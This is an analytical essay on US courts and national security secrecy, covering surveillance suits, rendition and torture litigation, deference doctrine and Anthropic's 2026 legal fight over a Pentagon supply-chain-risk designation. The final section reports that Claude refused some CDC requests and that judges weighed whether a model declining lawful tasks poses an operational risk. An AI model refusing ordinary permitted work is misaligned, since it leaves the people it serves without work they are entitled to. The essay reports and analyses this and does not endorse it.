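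The Ninth Circuit held that the program had violated FISA and might well have been unconstitutional. It also held that the Fourth Amendment requires prosecutors to tell defendants when they use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance. But the judges upheld the convictions because the classified record convinced them that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that the classified record did not support any contrary impression left by officials' public statements. Officials had apparently exaggerated the program's usefulness in the statements that made the challenge possible.

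The longest-running of these cases is still open. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, at a New York airport in September 2011 as he tried to fly to Turkey. The government said he was going to join a terrorist group in Pakistan. After it told him it had evidence from traditional FISA surveillance, he pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. He was already in prison when the government disclosed that some of this evidence derived from earlier, warrantless collection under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, this time keeping the right to appeal.

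The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2019) upheld the incidental collection of Hasbajrami's emails with foreigners. It was more troubled that agents might have later searched for him in the databases where agencies store what they collect under Section 702. Agents can search these databases for an American's name or email address, and at oral argument the government would not say whether anyone had searched for Hasbajrami. The court held that such a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must be reasonable in itself, and told the trial court to find out what had happened.

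The government then gave the trial court a classified account of the searches. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall (2025) ruled that agents presumptively needed a warrant. She compared the stored messages to a cell phone that police lawfully take from someone they arrest but may not search without a warrant. Without a warrant requirement, she wrote, the government could collect Americans' communications and search them on demand. The government had urged her to leave the matter to the FISC because of its expertise. She answered that the FISC's experience did not make her incapable of deciding, and that the defendant before her had constitutional rights at stake.

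Most of the judge's account of the searches is blacked out in the public version of her ruling. She accepted that the searches served national security, which can sometimes excuse the lack of a warrant. But agents had made them over many months, and the government could not explain how getting a warrant would have caused a delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), hers is the first court to require a warrant for such searches, and its ruling conflicts with a 2024 decision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

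Hasbajrami gained nothing from it directly. DeArcy Hall declined to exclude the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith, long before they could have known that they needed a warrant. Hasbajrami appealed again. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) supported him and sought a partial reversal. The Second Circuit heard argument on April 28, 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

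### Leaks, admissions and prosecutions

Critics of these rules say that courts review secret surveillance only after a leak, an official acknowledgment or a prosecution. The cases largely support this, but they also show that a leak alone does little to help plaintiffs. The *Jewel* plaintiffs failed despite having leaked documents and an inside witness, and the *Al-Haramain* plaintiffs failed even though their lawyers had held the proof. The ACLU succeeded because the government confirmed a leaked order that covered the ACLU's own phone company.

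Official acknowledgment of a program is not enough either if its details stay secret. The NSA had admitted a great deal about Upstream, including that it monitored at least one circuit carrying international traffic. Wikimedia used those admissions to produce enough evidence of standing, but the court still dismissed its suit because the government would have needed secret details to answer it. This gives officials considerable control over which suits can go ahead, because they can describe a program in general terms to reassure the public and then use the details they kept secret to stop a court from ruling on it.

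A prosecution avoids the problem because the government has to reveal something to use its evidence. FISA then allows the judge to examine the rest of the surveillance file privately. Yet Moalin and Hasbajrami both learned of the surveillance after their convictions, and only because earlier disclosures had embarrassed the government. Prosecutions also reach very few of the people affected. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, almost none of whom will ever appear in an American court. Even a judge who rules for a defendant on the law can still leave the conviction in place, as happened to Moalin.

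Companies that receive surveillance orders are a partial exception because they know about the orders and can contest them before the FISC without waiting for a leak, but their customers have no such right. If a classified AGI program trained its models on Americans' messages but never used the messages as evidence against anyone, the duty to notify defendants would not apply, and the people who wrote them would probably never find out.

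## Rendition and torture suits and the missing damages remedy

People who say the CIA abducted them can describe months of imprisonment, while people who sue over surveillance usually struggle to prove that the government did anything to them. In extraordinary rendition, American officials secretly transfer a terrorism suspect to another country without a court's approval. Foreign or American interrogators hold and question him there, often using methods that American law forbids.

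The state secrets privilege ended some of the lawsuits over rendition. Others failed because judges decided that the law gave victims no right to damages, whatever officials had done. Leaks and declassified documents can't help plaintiffs in those cases, because their problem isn't a lack of evidence. The lack of a damages remedy is especially serious for people who have already come home from a secret prison, since an order to release them would be useless.

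### Suing federal officials for money

The United States is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which the widows used in *Reynolds*, excludes claims that arise abroad and does not cover violations of the Constitution as such. An 1871 statute lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials.

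The Supreme Court partly filled this gap in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971). Webster Bivens alleged that federal narcotics agents had entered his apartment without a warrant and used unreasonable force to arrest him. The Court let him sue the agents personally for violating the Fourth Amendment, although no statute said he could. It noted that no "special factors" gave judges reason to hesitate. The Court accepted two more kinds of Bivens claim, for sex discrimination in 1979 and for denying a prisoner medical care in 1980, and has refused to add others since.

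Special factors became the usual reason for refusing a damages remedy. Justice Sotomayor's partial dissent in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) traced their history. The Court never defined the phrase, but asked whether judges were well suited to weigh the costs and benefits of a damages suit without guidance from Congress. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), it refused to let foreigners detained after September 11 sue senior Justice Department officials. The suit would have required inquiry into how officials made security policy, and the Court feared that the threat of personal liability would deter officials from urgent and lawful action in a crisis. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), it rejected a suit by the parents of a Mexican child whom a border agent had shot across the border, because the case affected foreign relations and border security.

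The facts of *Egbert* were much closer to those of *Bivens*. Robert Boule, an American, ran a bed-and-breakfast called the Smuggler's Inn beside the Canadian border and worked as a paid government informant. He alleged that a Border Patrol agent, Erik Egbert, came onto his property without a warrant and threw him to the ground while checking the immigration status of a Turkish guest, who was in the country lawfully. When Boule complained, Egbert allegedly got the tax authorities to investigate him.

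All nine justices rejected Boule's retaliation claim, and six rejected his excessive force claim. LexisNexis' *Supreme Court on Border Bivens* (2022) records that Justice Thomas wrote for five of the six, while Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. Judges had previously asked whether a case differed meaningfully from the Court's earlier Bivens cases and, if so, whether special factors weighed against allowing the claim. Thomas largely reduced this to whether there is "any reason to think that Congress might be better equipped" to create the remedy (quoted in Criminal Legal News), and a judge can nearly always think of such a reason. An alternative procedure created by Congress or the executive can also rule out damages, even if it gives the victim less than full relief. Sotomayor objected that the majority had rewritten a test only five years old and stretched national security "beyond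 recognition" to cover a scuffle in a driveway.

*Egbert* did not overrule *Bivens*, but it left very little room for *Bivens* claims in security cases. The journalist suing over her copied messages would be challenging a warrantless search, as Bivens did, but her suit would be against intelligence officials over a national security program, which gives a judge an easy reason to leave the matter to Congress. She could not bring a *Bivens* claim against the agency or its contractor, because the Court allows such claims only against individuals. She could still ask for an injunction if the copying continued.

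### Khaled El-Masri and Maher Arar

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, took a bus to Macedonia at the end of 2003. Border police detained him, apparently because his name resembled an al Qaeda suspect's. By his account, they held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to a CIA team, which beat him, drugged him, and flew him to a prison in Afghanistan. In May 2004 the agency flew him to Albania and left him on a road at night.

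El-Masri sued the former CIA director George Tenet, several unnamed CIA employees, and three aviation companies and their staff. His claims rested on Bivens and the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear some suits by foreigners for violations of international law. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the trial judge dismissed the case. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), three judges of the Fourth Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. They accepted that the press and public officials had discussed rendition at length, but thought El-Masri could not prove who was responsible without showing how the CIA staffed and supervised its secret operations.

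The judges also thought the defendants could not defend themselves without revealing how the CIA gathers intelligence. The Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), a later torture case, lists the three defenses they had considered: that nobody treated El-Masri as he claimed, that these defendants had no part in it, or that their part did not make them liable. On this reasoning, such a suit fails whether or not the plaintiff's claims are true. In July 2007 the CIA's inspector general concluded that the agency had lacked a sufficient basis for seizing El-Masri. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case that October, and the public did not learn of the inspector general's finding until 2014, when the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its own investigation.

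The lack of a damages remedy decided Maher Arar's case. Arar, a Canadian citizen born in Syria, was changing planes in New York in September 2002 when American officials detained him on suspicion of belonging to al Qaeda. He asked them to send him to Canada. They flew him to Jordan instead, and from there he was taken to Syria. He said interrogators there beat him with an electrical cable and kept him for ten months in a cell the size of a grave. Syria released him after about a year without charging him.

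Arar sued Attorney General John Ashcroft and other officials, alleging that they had sent him to Syria so that interrogators there would torture him. In *Arar v. Ashcroft* (2009), the full Second Circuit ruled against him, seven to four. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs found special factors throughout the case, because it would require a court to examine security policy, dealings with foreign governments and classified evidence, much of it behind closed doors. He also worried about graymail, as Rehnquist had in *Tenet v. Doe*. He concluded that only Congress could create a right to damages for victims of rendition.

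Congress had created a right to sue for damages over torture in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. But that statute covers only people who act under the authority of a foreign nation, and the majority held that American officials applying American immigration law did not. Judge Rosemary Pooler disagreed because Arar alleged that the officials had conspired with Syria.

Judge Guido Calabresi's most telling objection was that the majority should have ruled on the state secrets privilege, which the government had claimed in the trial court, because the privilege already exists to protect secrets and a judge applying it must at least examine whether a secret is at stake. By treating the mere possibility of secrets as a reason to deny any remedy, the majority gave the government the benefit of the privilege without that scrutiny. Jacobs's better argument was that rendition involves foreign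 relations even when nothing about it is secret. It is still odd that judges say they can't create a right to damages without Congress when they themselves developed the privilege that defeats such claims, which Congress has never enacted.

### The company that planned the flights

The vote was closest in the Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). The five plaintiffs sued only Jeppesen, a company, under the Alien Tort Statute, so they did not need *Bivens*. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian living legally in Britain, said interrogators in Morocco broke his bones and cut him all over with a scalpel. He said he then lost at least 40 pounds in four months in a dark CIA prison in Afghanistan. Ahmed Agiza said his captors in Egypt gave him electric shocks. The plaintiffs said Sweden had publicly acknowledged almost everything about Agiza's transfer.

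The plaintiffs had about 1,800 pages of public material. A former Jeppesen employee also swore that a company director had spoken of "the torture flights" and said they paid very well.

Judge Raymond Fisher, writing for the majority, assumed that the men might be able to prove their case without secret evidence and that Jeppesen might not need any for its defense. He still dismissed the suit because, whether or not Jeppesen had helped the CIA, it could say "precious little" about its conduct without revealing how the agency does or does not operate. He doubted that restrictions on testimony would help, because even separating secret from ordinary evidence could reveal secrets. He did not hold that the rendition program itself was secret, since President Bush had acknowledged it. Judge Carlos Bea, who according to Lawfare (2010) broke the tie, would have applied the Totten bar.

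Judge Michael Hawkins, writing for the five dissenters, pointed out that Jeppesen had not answered the complaint, so nobody knew what its defense would be. He would have sent the case back for the trial judge to rule on particular evidence. The dissent is persuasive about the claim that Jeppesen should have known what the flights were for. A jury could have compared what the company did with public State Department reports on torture in the countries where the planes landed. The majority's partial answer was that most of the press reports the men relied on appeared after the flights.

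Fisher suggested other remedies. The government could pay the men voluntarily, as it had paid Japanese Latin Americans whom it interned during the Second World War. Congress could investigate, approve compensation for them or create a right to sue. The court also ordered the government to pay all parties' costs for the appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011, and the United States has not publicly compensated any of the five men.

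### Suing before and after a targeted killing

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American-born cleric in Yemen. The press had reported that officials had put Anwar on a kill list. Judge John Bates dismissed *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* that December, ruling that Nasser lacked standing. A parent can sometimes sue for an adult child who has no access to a court, but Bates found that Anwar could have gained access by surrendering at an American embassy and had shown no wish to sue.

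Bates also relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. To rule for the father, he would have had to decide whether Anwar was dangerous enough to kill, using intelligence that changed from day to day. He admitted that the result was unsettling. The government needed a judge's approval to wiretap an American abroad, yet it argued that no judge could review a decision to kill one. The government had also claimed the state secrets privilege, but Bates did not need to rule on it.

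In September 2011 a drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi and another American, Samir Khan. Two weeks later a second strike killed Anwar's 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, also a citizen. Nasser al-Aulaqi and Khan's mother sued the former defense secretary Leon Panetta and three other officials for damages.

In April 2014, Judge Rosemary Collyer held in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* that, contrary to Bates's view, the political question doctrine did not prevent her from hearing the case. She found no constitutional violation in the deaths of Khan and Abdulrahman, because officials had not deliberately targeted them. She held that the complaint plausibly alleged that officials had killed Anwar without due process, but dismissed that claim too, because special factors ruled out damages against officials for conducting a war. The government therefore did not have to claim the privilege, and it avoided any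 referral to an inspector general under the Justice Department's 2009 policy.

These rulings left the family almost no opportunity to sue. Before the strike, the father lacked standing, and after it he could seek only damages, to which he had no right. A target who sued for himself would have had a better argument on standing. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived several air strikes in Syria, tried this in 2017. Collyer let his claim proceed at first, then dismissed it in 2019 because of the state secrets privilege. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit held that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the United States was responsible for the strikes.

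### What Canada and the European court found

Canada set up a public inquiry into Arar's case under Justice Dennis O'Connor, who heard much of the evidence in private. In 2006 O'Connor reported that he had found no evidence that Arar had committed an offense or threatened Canada's security. The Canadian police had given the United States inaccurate information about Arar, including a description of him and his wife as suspected Islamic extremists, and American officials had very likely relied on that information. In January 2007 the prime minister apologized and Canada paid Arar C$10.5 million plus legal costs. The United States had refused to take part in the inquiry and kept him on its watch list.

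El-Masri sued Macedonia in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states. Macedonia's government said that he had stayed at the hotel freely and then left for Kosovo. In December 2012, 17 judges unanimously found his account true beyond reasonable doubt. They relied on flight records, a German criminal investigation, tests of his hair and a statement by a former Macedonian interior minister, who said that the police had held him at the CIA's request. Because El-Masri had produced strong evidence and only the state could know the rest, the judges required Macedonia to explain what had happened, and it could not. They held Macedonia responsible for the CIA's treatment of him at the airport, which they called torture, and awarded him €60,000.

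In two judgments of July 2014, the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had knowingly hosted a secret CIA prison. Poland had refused to hand over confidential documents on the court's terms, so the judges drew inferences against it. The court awarded €100,000 each to Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah. The U.S. Supreme Court later rejected Abu Zubaydah's request for evidence.

The European rulings undermine the idea that nobody could establish the truth of such allegations without the secret files. But they don't prove that an American trial would have been safe, because the European judges did not have to name CIA officers or examine the agency's methods, and a foreign court's finding does not confirm anything on the CIA's behalf. An American court applying *Reynolds* also can't treat the government's silence as evidence against it.

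### Contractors who had to answer

In *Salim v. Mitchell*, the American government allowed a CIA torture case to proceed. Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ahmed Ben Soud, whom the CIA had held in Afghanistan, sued in 2015 with the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in a CIA prison there. They sued Mitchell and Jessen, the psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation program, under the Alien Tort Statute.

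The Senate committee's 2014 summary had already described the program and what happened to the three men. The government did not ask the judge to dismiss the case. It sent lawyers to oversee the exchange of evidence and later claimed the privilege only over particular documents and testimony. In August 2017, weeks before the trial date, the psychologists settled on confidential terms. They acknowledged working with the CIA on a coercive interrogation program but said they had neither known about nor consented to the abuse of these men. The law of privilege had not changed since *Jeppesen*, but officials had published the central facts and chose not to argue that a trial would be too dangerous.

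*Al Shimari v. CACI* went further. Three Iraqis sued CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the Army at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003. They alleged that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning through sexual assault, attacks by dogs and other abuse, though not that CACI's employees had abused them personally. The first jury deadlocked in April 2024, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). That November, a second jury awarded each man $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages.

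The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one. CACI claimed to share the government's immunity, but a contractor shares it only for acts the government authorized, and CACI never argued that the Army had authorized the acts in this case. CACI also invoked the political question doctrine. Judge Henry Floyd answered that torture is unlawful and that judges can decide whether conduct was lawful, even though they may be unable to decide whether a military decision was reasonable.

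Secrecy restricted the trial but did not prevent it. The government withheld interrogation plans and reports and the interrogators' names, so the interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms. CACI complained that the jury could not see their faces. Floyd agreed that this put the company at a disadvantage, but nine interrogators and interpreters had denied the abuse, and CACI had been able to contest every point that the judges in *El-Masri* thought impossible to try.

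The facts were also easier to discuss in public because the Army ran Abu Ghraib, photographs of the abuse had leaked in 2004, and two generals had published official investigations. The trial is therefore only a partial answer to Fisher's prediction that protective measures would fail in *Jeppesen*, where the CIA's secret relationships were the main issue. Where the men sued also mattered. In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit had thrown out very similar claims against CACI by two votes to one, holding that the federal interest in fighting wars displaced ordinary injury claims against contractors working under military command.

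The Abu Ghraib case survived every argument about secrecy and military judgment but failed for lack of a remedy. On June 23, 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, six justices held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) reports. The Court left open only claims corresponding to three eighteenth-century offenses: piracy, violating safe conducts, and infringing the rights of ambassadors. On August 28, the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, without questioning the jury's findings about what had happened at Abu Ghraib. The claims in *Salim* would now fail under *Cisco* too.

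The Iraqis had argued that their claims corresponded to piracy because CACI had acted cruelly, for profit and without authority in a place where no foreign government was in control. In a separate opinion, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum replied that piracy means robbery at sea. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) announced on November 30 that the three men had petitioned the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. The center, which represents them, says theirs is the only suit by victims of American torture after September 11 to reach trial.

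## How much weight judges give the executive's security judgments

Most of the plaintiffs in the surveillance and rendition suits lost before a judge decided whether the government had broken the law. Plaintiffs who get that far still face deference to the executive's judgment. Depending on how strong that deference is, a judge may treat an official's view as expert opinion and still disagree with it, accept any reasonable view, or decline to examine the view at all. In 2026, two federal courts considered the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from defense work. They had largely the same facts but reached opposite results, partly because they disagreed about how much to defer to the Pentagon.

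### Why judges defer

Security officials usually know more about danger than judges do. An analyst who has followed one militant group for ten years may understand an intercepted phone call that would mean nothing to a judge. Officials also see intelligence that never reaches a court. Justice Kennedy conceded this in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), writing that most federal judges do not "begin the day with briefings" on new threats to the country, but he still ruled against the government.

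Judges also point to the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and fund the armed forces. Another reason for deference is that voters can punish a president or his party for misjudging a threat. Federal judges hold office for life, so a judge who wrongly blocked a security measure would not answer to voters for any deaths that followed.

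These reasons support accepting some official judgments much more than others. Expertise is a good reason to accept an analyst's forecast of what a hostile government will do, but a poor reason to accept an official's reading of a statute, because judges are trained to interpret statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. A judge who lacks the executive's intelligence can also get some of it by reading the classified file. Voters can punish a president only for mistakes they hear about, so the argument from accountability is weakest when the program is secret.

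### When the Supreme Court accepted the government's judgment

Government lawyers who want deference often start with *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Trident submarine base. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether a person might someday betray secrets, and that outsiders cannot judge how much risk is acceptable. He left Congress free to allow such review.

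In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court extended deference to a case about speech. An American human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant organization, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. Congress had made it a crime to train any group on the State Department's list of terrorist organizations. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, accepted the view of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the government had produced no evidence that this kind of teaching would have those effects.

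In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld, five to four, President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. As a candidate, he had called for keeping Muslims out of the United States. Roberts considered those statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on something other than hostility to Muslims. He concluded that it could, citing federal agencies' review of how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. Justice Sotomayor objected that the government had refused to disclose the review's report, which was only 17 pages long.

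In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. Congress and the executive feared that China could obtain data on 170 million American users. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to use the app that way. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's prediction, though they decided the case without using the classified evidence it had submitted.

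### When it did not

The government has lost several cases in which its claims of danger were at least as serious. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary of defense swore that a stoppage would endanger troops in the field. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled against Truman, six to three, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories to settle strikes and decided against it. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that presidential power is greatest when the president acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will, and this became the standard account of presidential power.

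In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the government predicted grave harm if two newspapers published a secret history of the Vietnam War, and it tried to stop them. The Court ruled, six to three, that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship before publication. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

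The other two cases concerned imprisonment. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the military was holding Hamdi, an American citizen, without trial, based on a nine-page statement by a Pentagon official who had no firsthand knowledge of his capture in Afghanistan. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, concluded that Hamdi was entitled to know the factual basis for his detention and to dispute it before a neutral decision-maker. She would have let the government use hearsay at that hearing and start with a presumption in its favor. The government sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia that autumn without giving him a hearing.

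*Boumediene* gave foreign prisoners at Guantanamo the right to challenge their detention in federal court. Five months later a trial judge, Richard Leon, ordered the release of five of the six men who had brought the case, because the government's main accusation rested on a single unnamed source.

The outcomes depended partly on what the judges had to decide. Egan and TikTok could win only if a court rejected an official's forecast. In *Youngstown*, the justices could believe everything the secretary of defense said about steel and still rule against Truman, because the question was whether he had the power to seize the mills. *Hamdi* and *Boumediene* were mostly about procedure, and judges have reviewed imprisonment for centuries. The Pentagon Papers case also depended on a forecast, but the law there put the burden of proof on the government.

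Congress's position also explains much of the difference between these cases. Congress had passed the laws that the government was defending in the TikTok and PKK cases, and it had refused Truman the power he claimed. But its position does not explain *Boumediene*, in which the Court ruled against Congress and the president together. A threat to liberty does not always make judges less deferential either. The Court deferred in the PKK case even though anyone who taught the group international law risked years in prison. Lawyers can often present the same dispute either as a forecast or as a question about legal power, and the fight over Anthropic was largely about which description was right.

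### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and fire without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted those terms for about two years. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead.

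According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations, and in January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

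Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

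The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

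Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently and assign review of a designation to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
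| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Reviewing court | Federal trial court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld, 2 to 1 (September 25) |

Under both statutes, Hegseth had to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

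The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. On April 8 three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

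That comparison is deferential even before the court considers whether Hegseth obeyed the law. The company's possible losses ran to billions of dollars, but almost any sum will look small when weighed against a war. Describing the alternative as managing the military's procurement also comes close to deciding the question. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, provided that it did so lawfully, so she was not managing its procurement.

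### Trust and the black box

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought its red lines were being crossed. The Pentagon would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, too, drew the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo.

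In her final ruling on August 27, Lin compared the memo with the evidence about the technology. Anthropic's science chief and its head of government business had sworn that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It dropped its claim about interference in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

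Lin answered that any AI supplier could do that. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and nobody can fully inspect how any of them reach their outputs. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, and she thought the reasons for it were poor. The company had openly insisted on contract terms and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and she found it a large leap from that to secret sabotage. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

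Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. His best argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious, because an officer whose software refuses a lawful order has the same problem whatever its maker's motives. Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into the model. It trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles, and the opinion quotes Amodei's description of the resulting "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas noted that the built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

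Katsas also relied on a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. He wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

These events look less alarming in Lin's account. In its briefs before her, the government focused on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but the company took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A court that demanded strong evidence would find little here. But Katsas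 asked only whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to see a risk, and a military planner could fairly worry about a tool that might refuse a request for reasons of its own.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. "Any person" describes Anthropic much more easily than "an adversary" does. A company that openly trains a model to decline certain tasks has not subverted anything, but it has arguably manipulated the product's design to deny the user some functions. That reading is a stretch, though, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts such as sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

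The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the opacity of AI. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it remained unpredictable, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Both suggested that these traits, together with the government's lack of trust in the company, might justify the designation. Lin reasoned that opacity could not be a reason to exclude one company, because every AI model is opaque.

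Each side has a point. Opacity makes trust more important, because a buyer who cannot inspect a product has to rely on the seller. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a similar case against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agrees that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

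This argument is too broad. The eight companies whose models the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May also make black boxes. If opacity plus distrust is enough, officials could exclude any of them by saying they no longer trusted it, and a judge would have no fact to check. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the uncertainty this creates for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, so its view is unsurprising, but the ruling does give contractors little guidance about how much disagreement the Pentagon will tolerate.

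### Was security the real reason?

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for what it had said in public, and that the security concern was a pretext. The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against a company for protected speech, even if the company has no right to a contract. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government had acted against the company's interests, but they disagreed about whether the speech had caused those actions.

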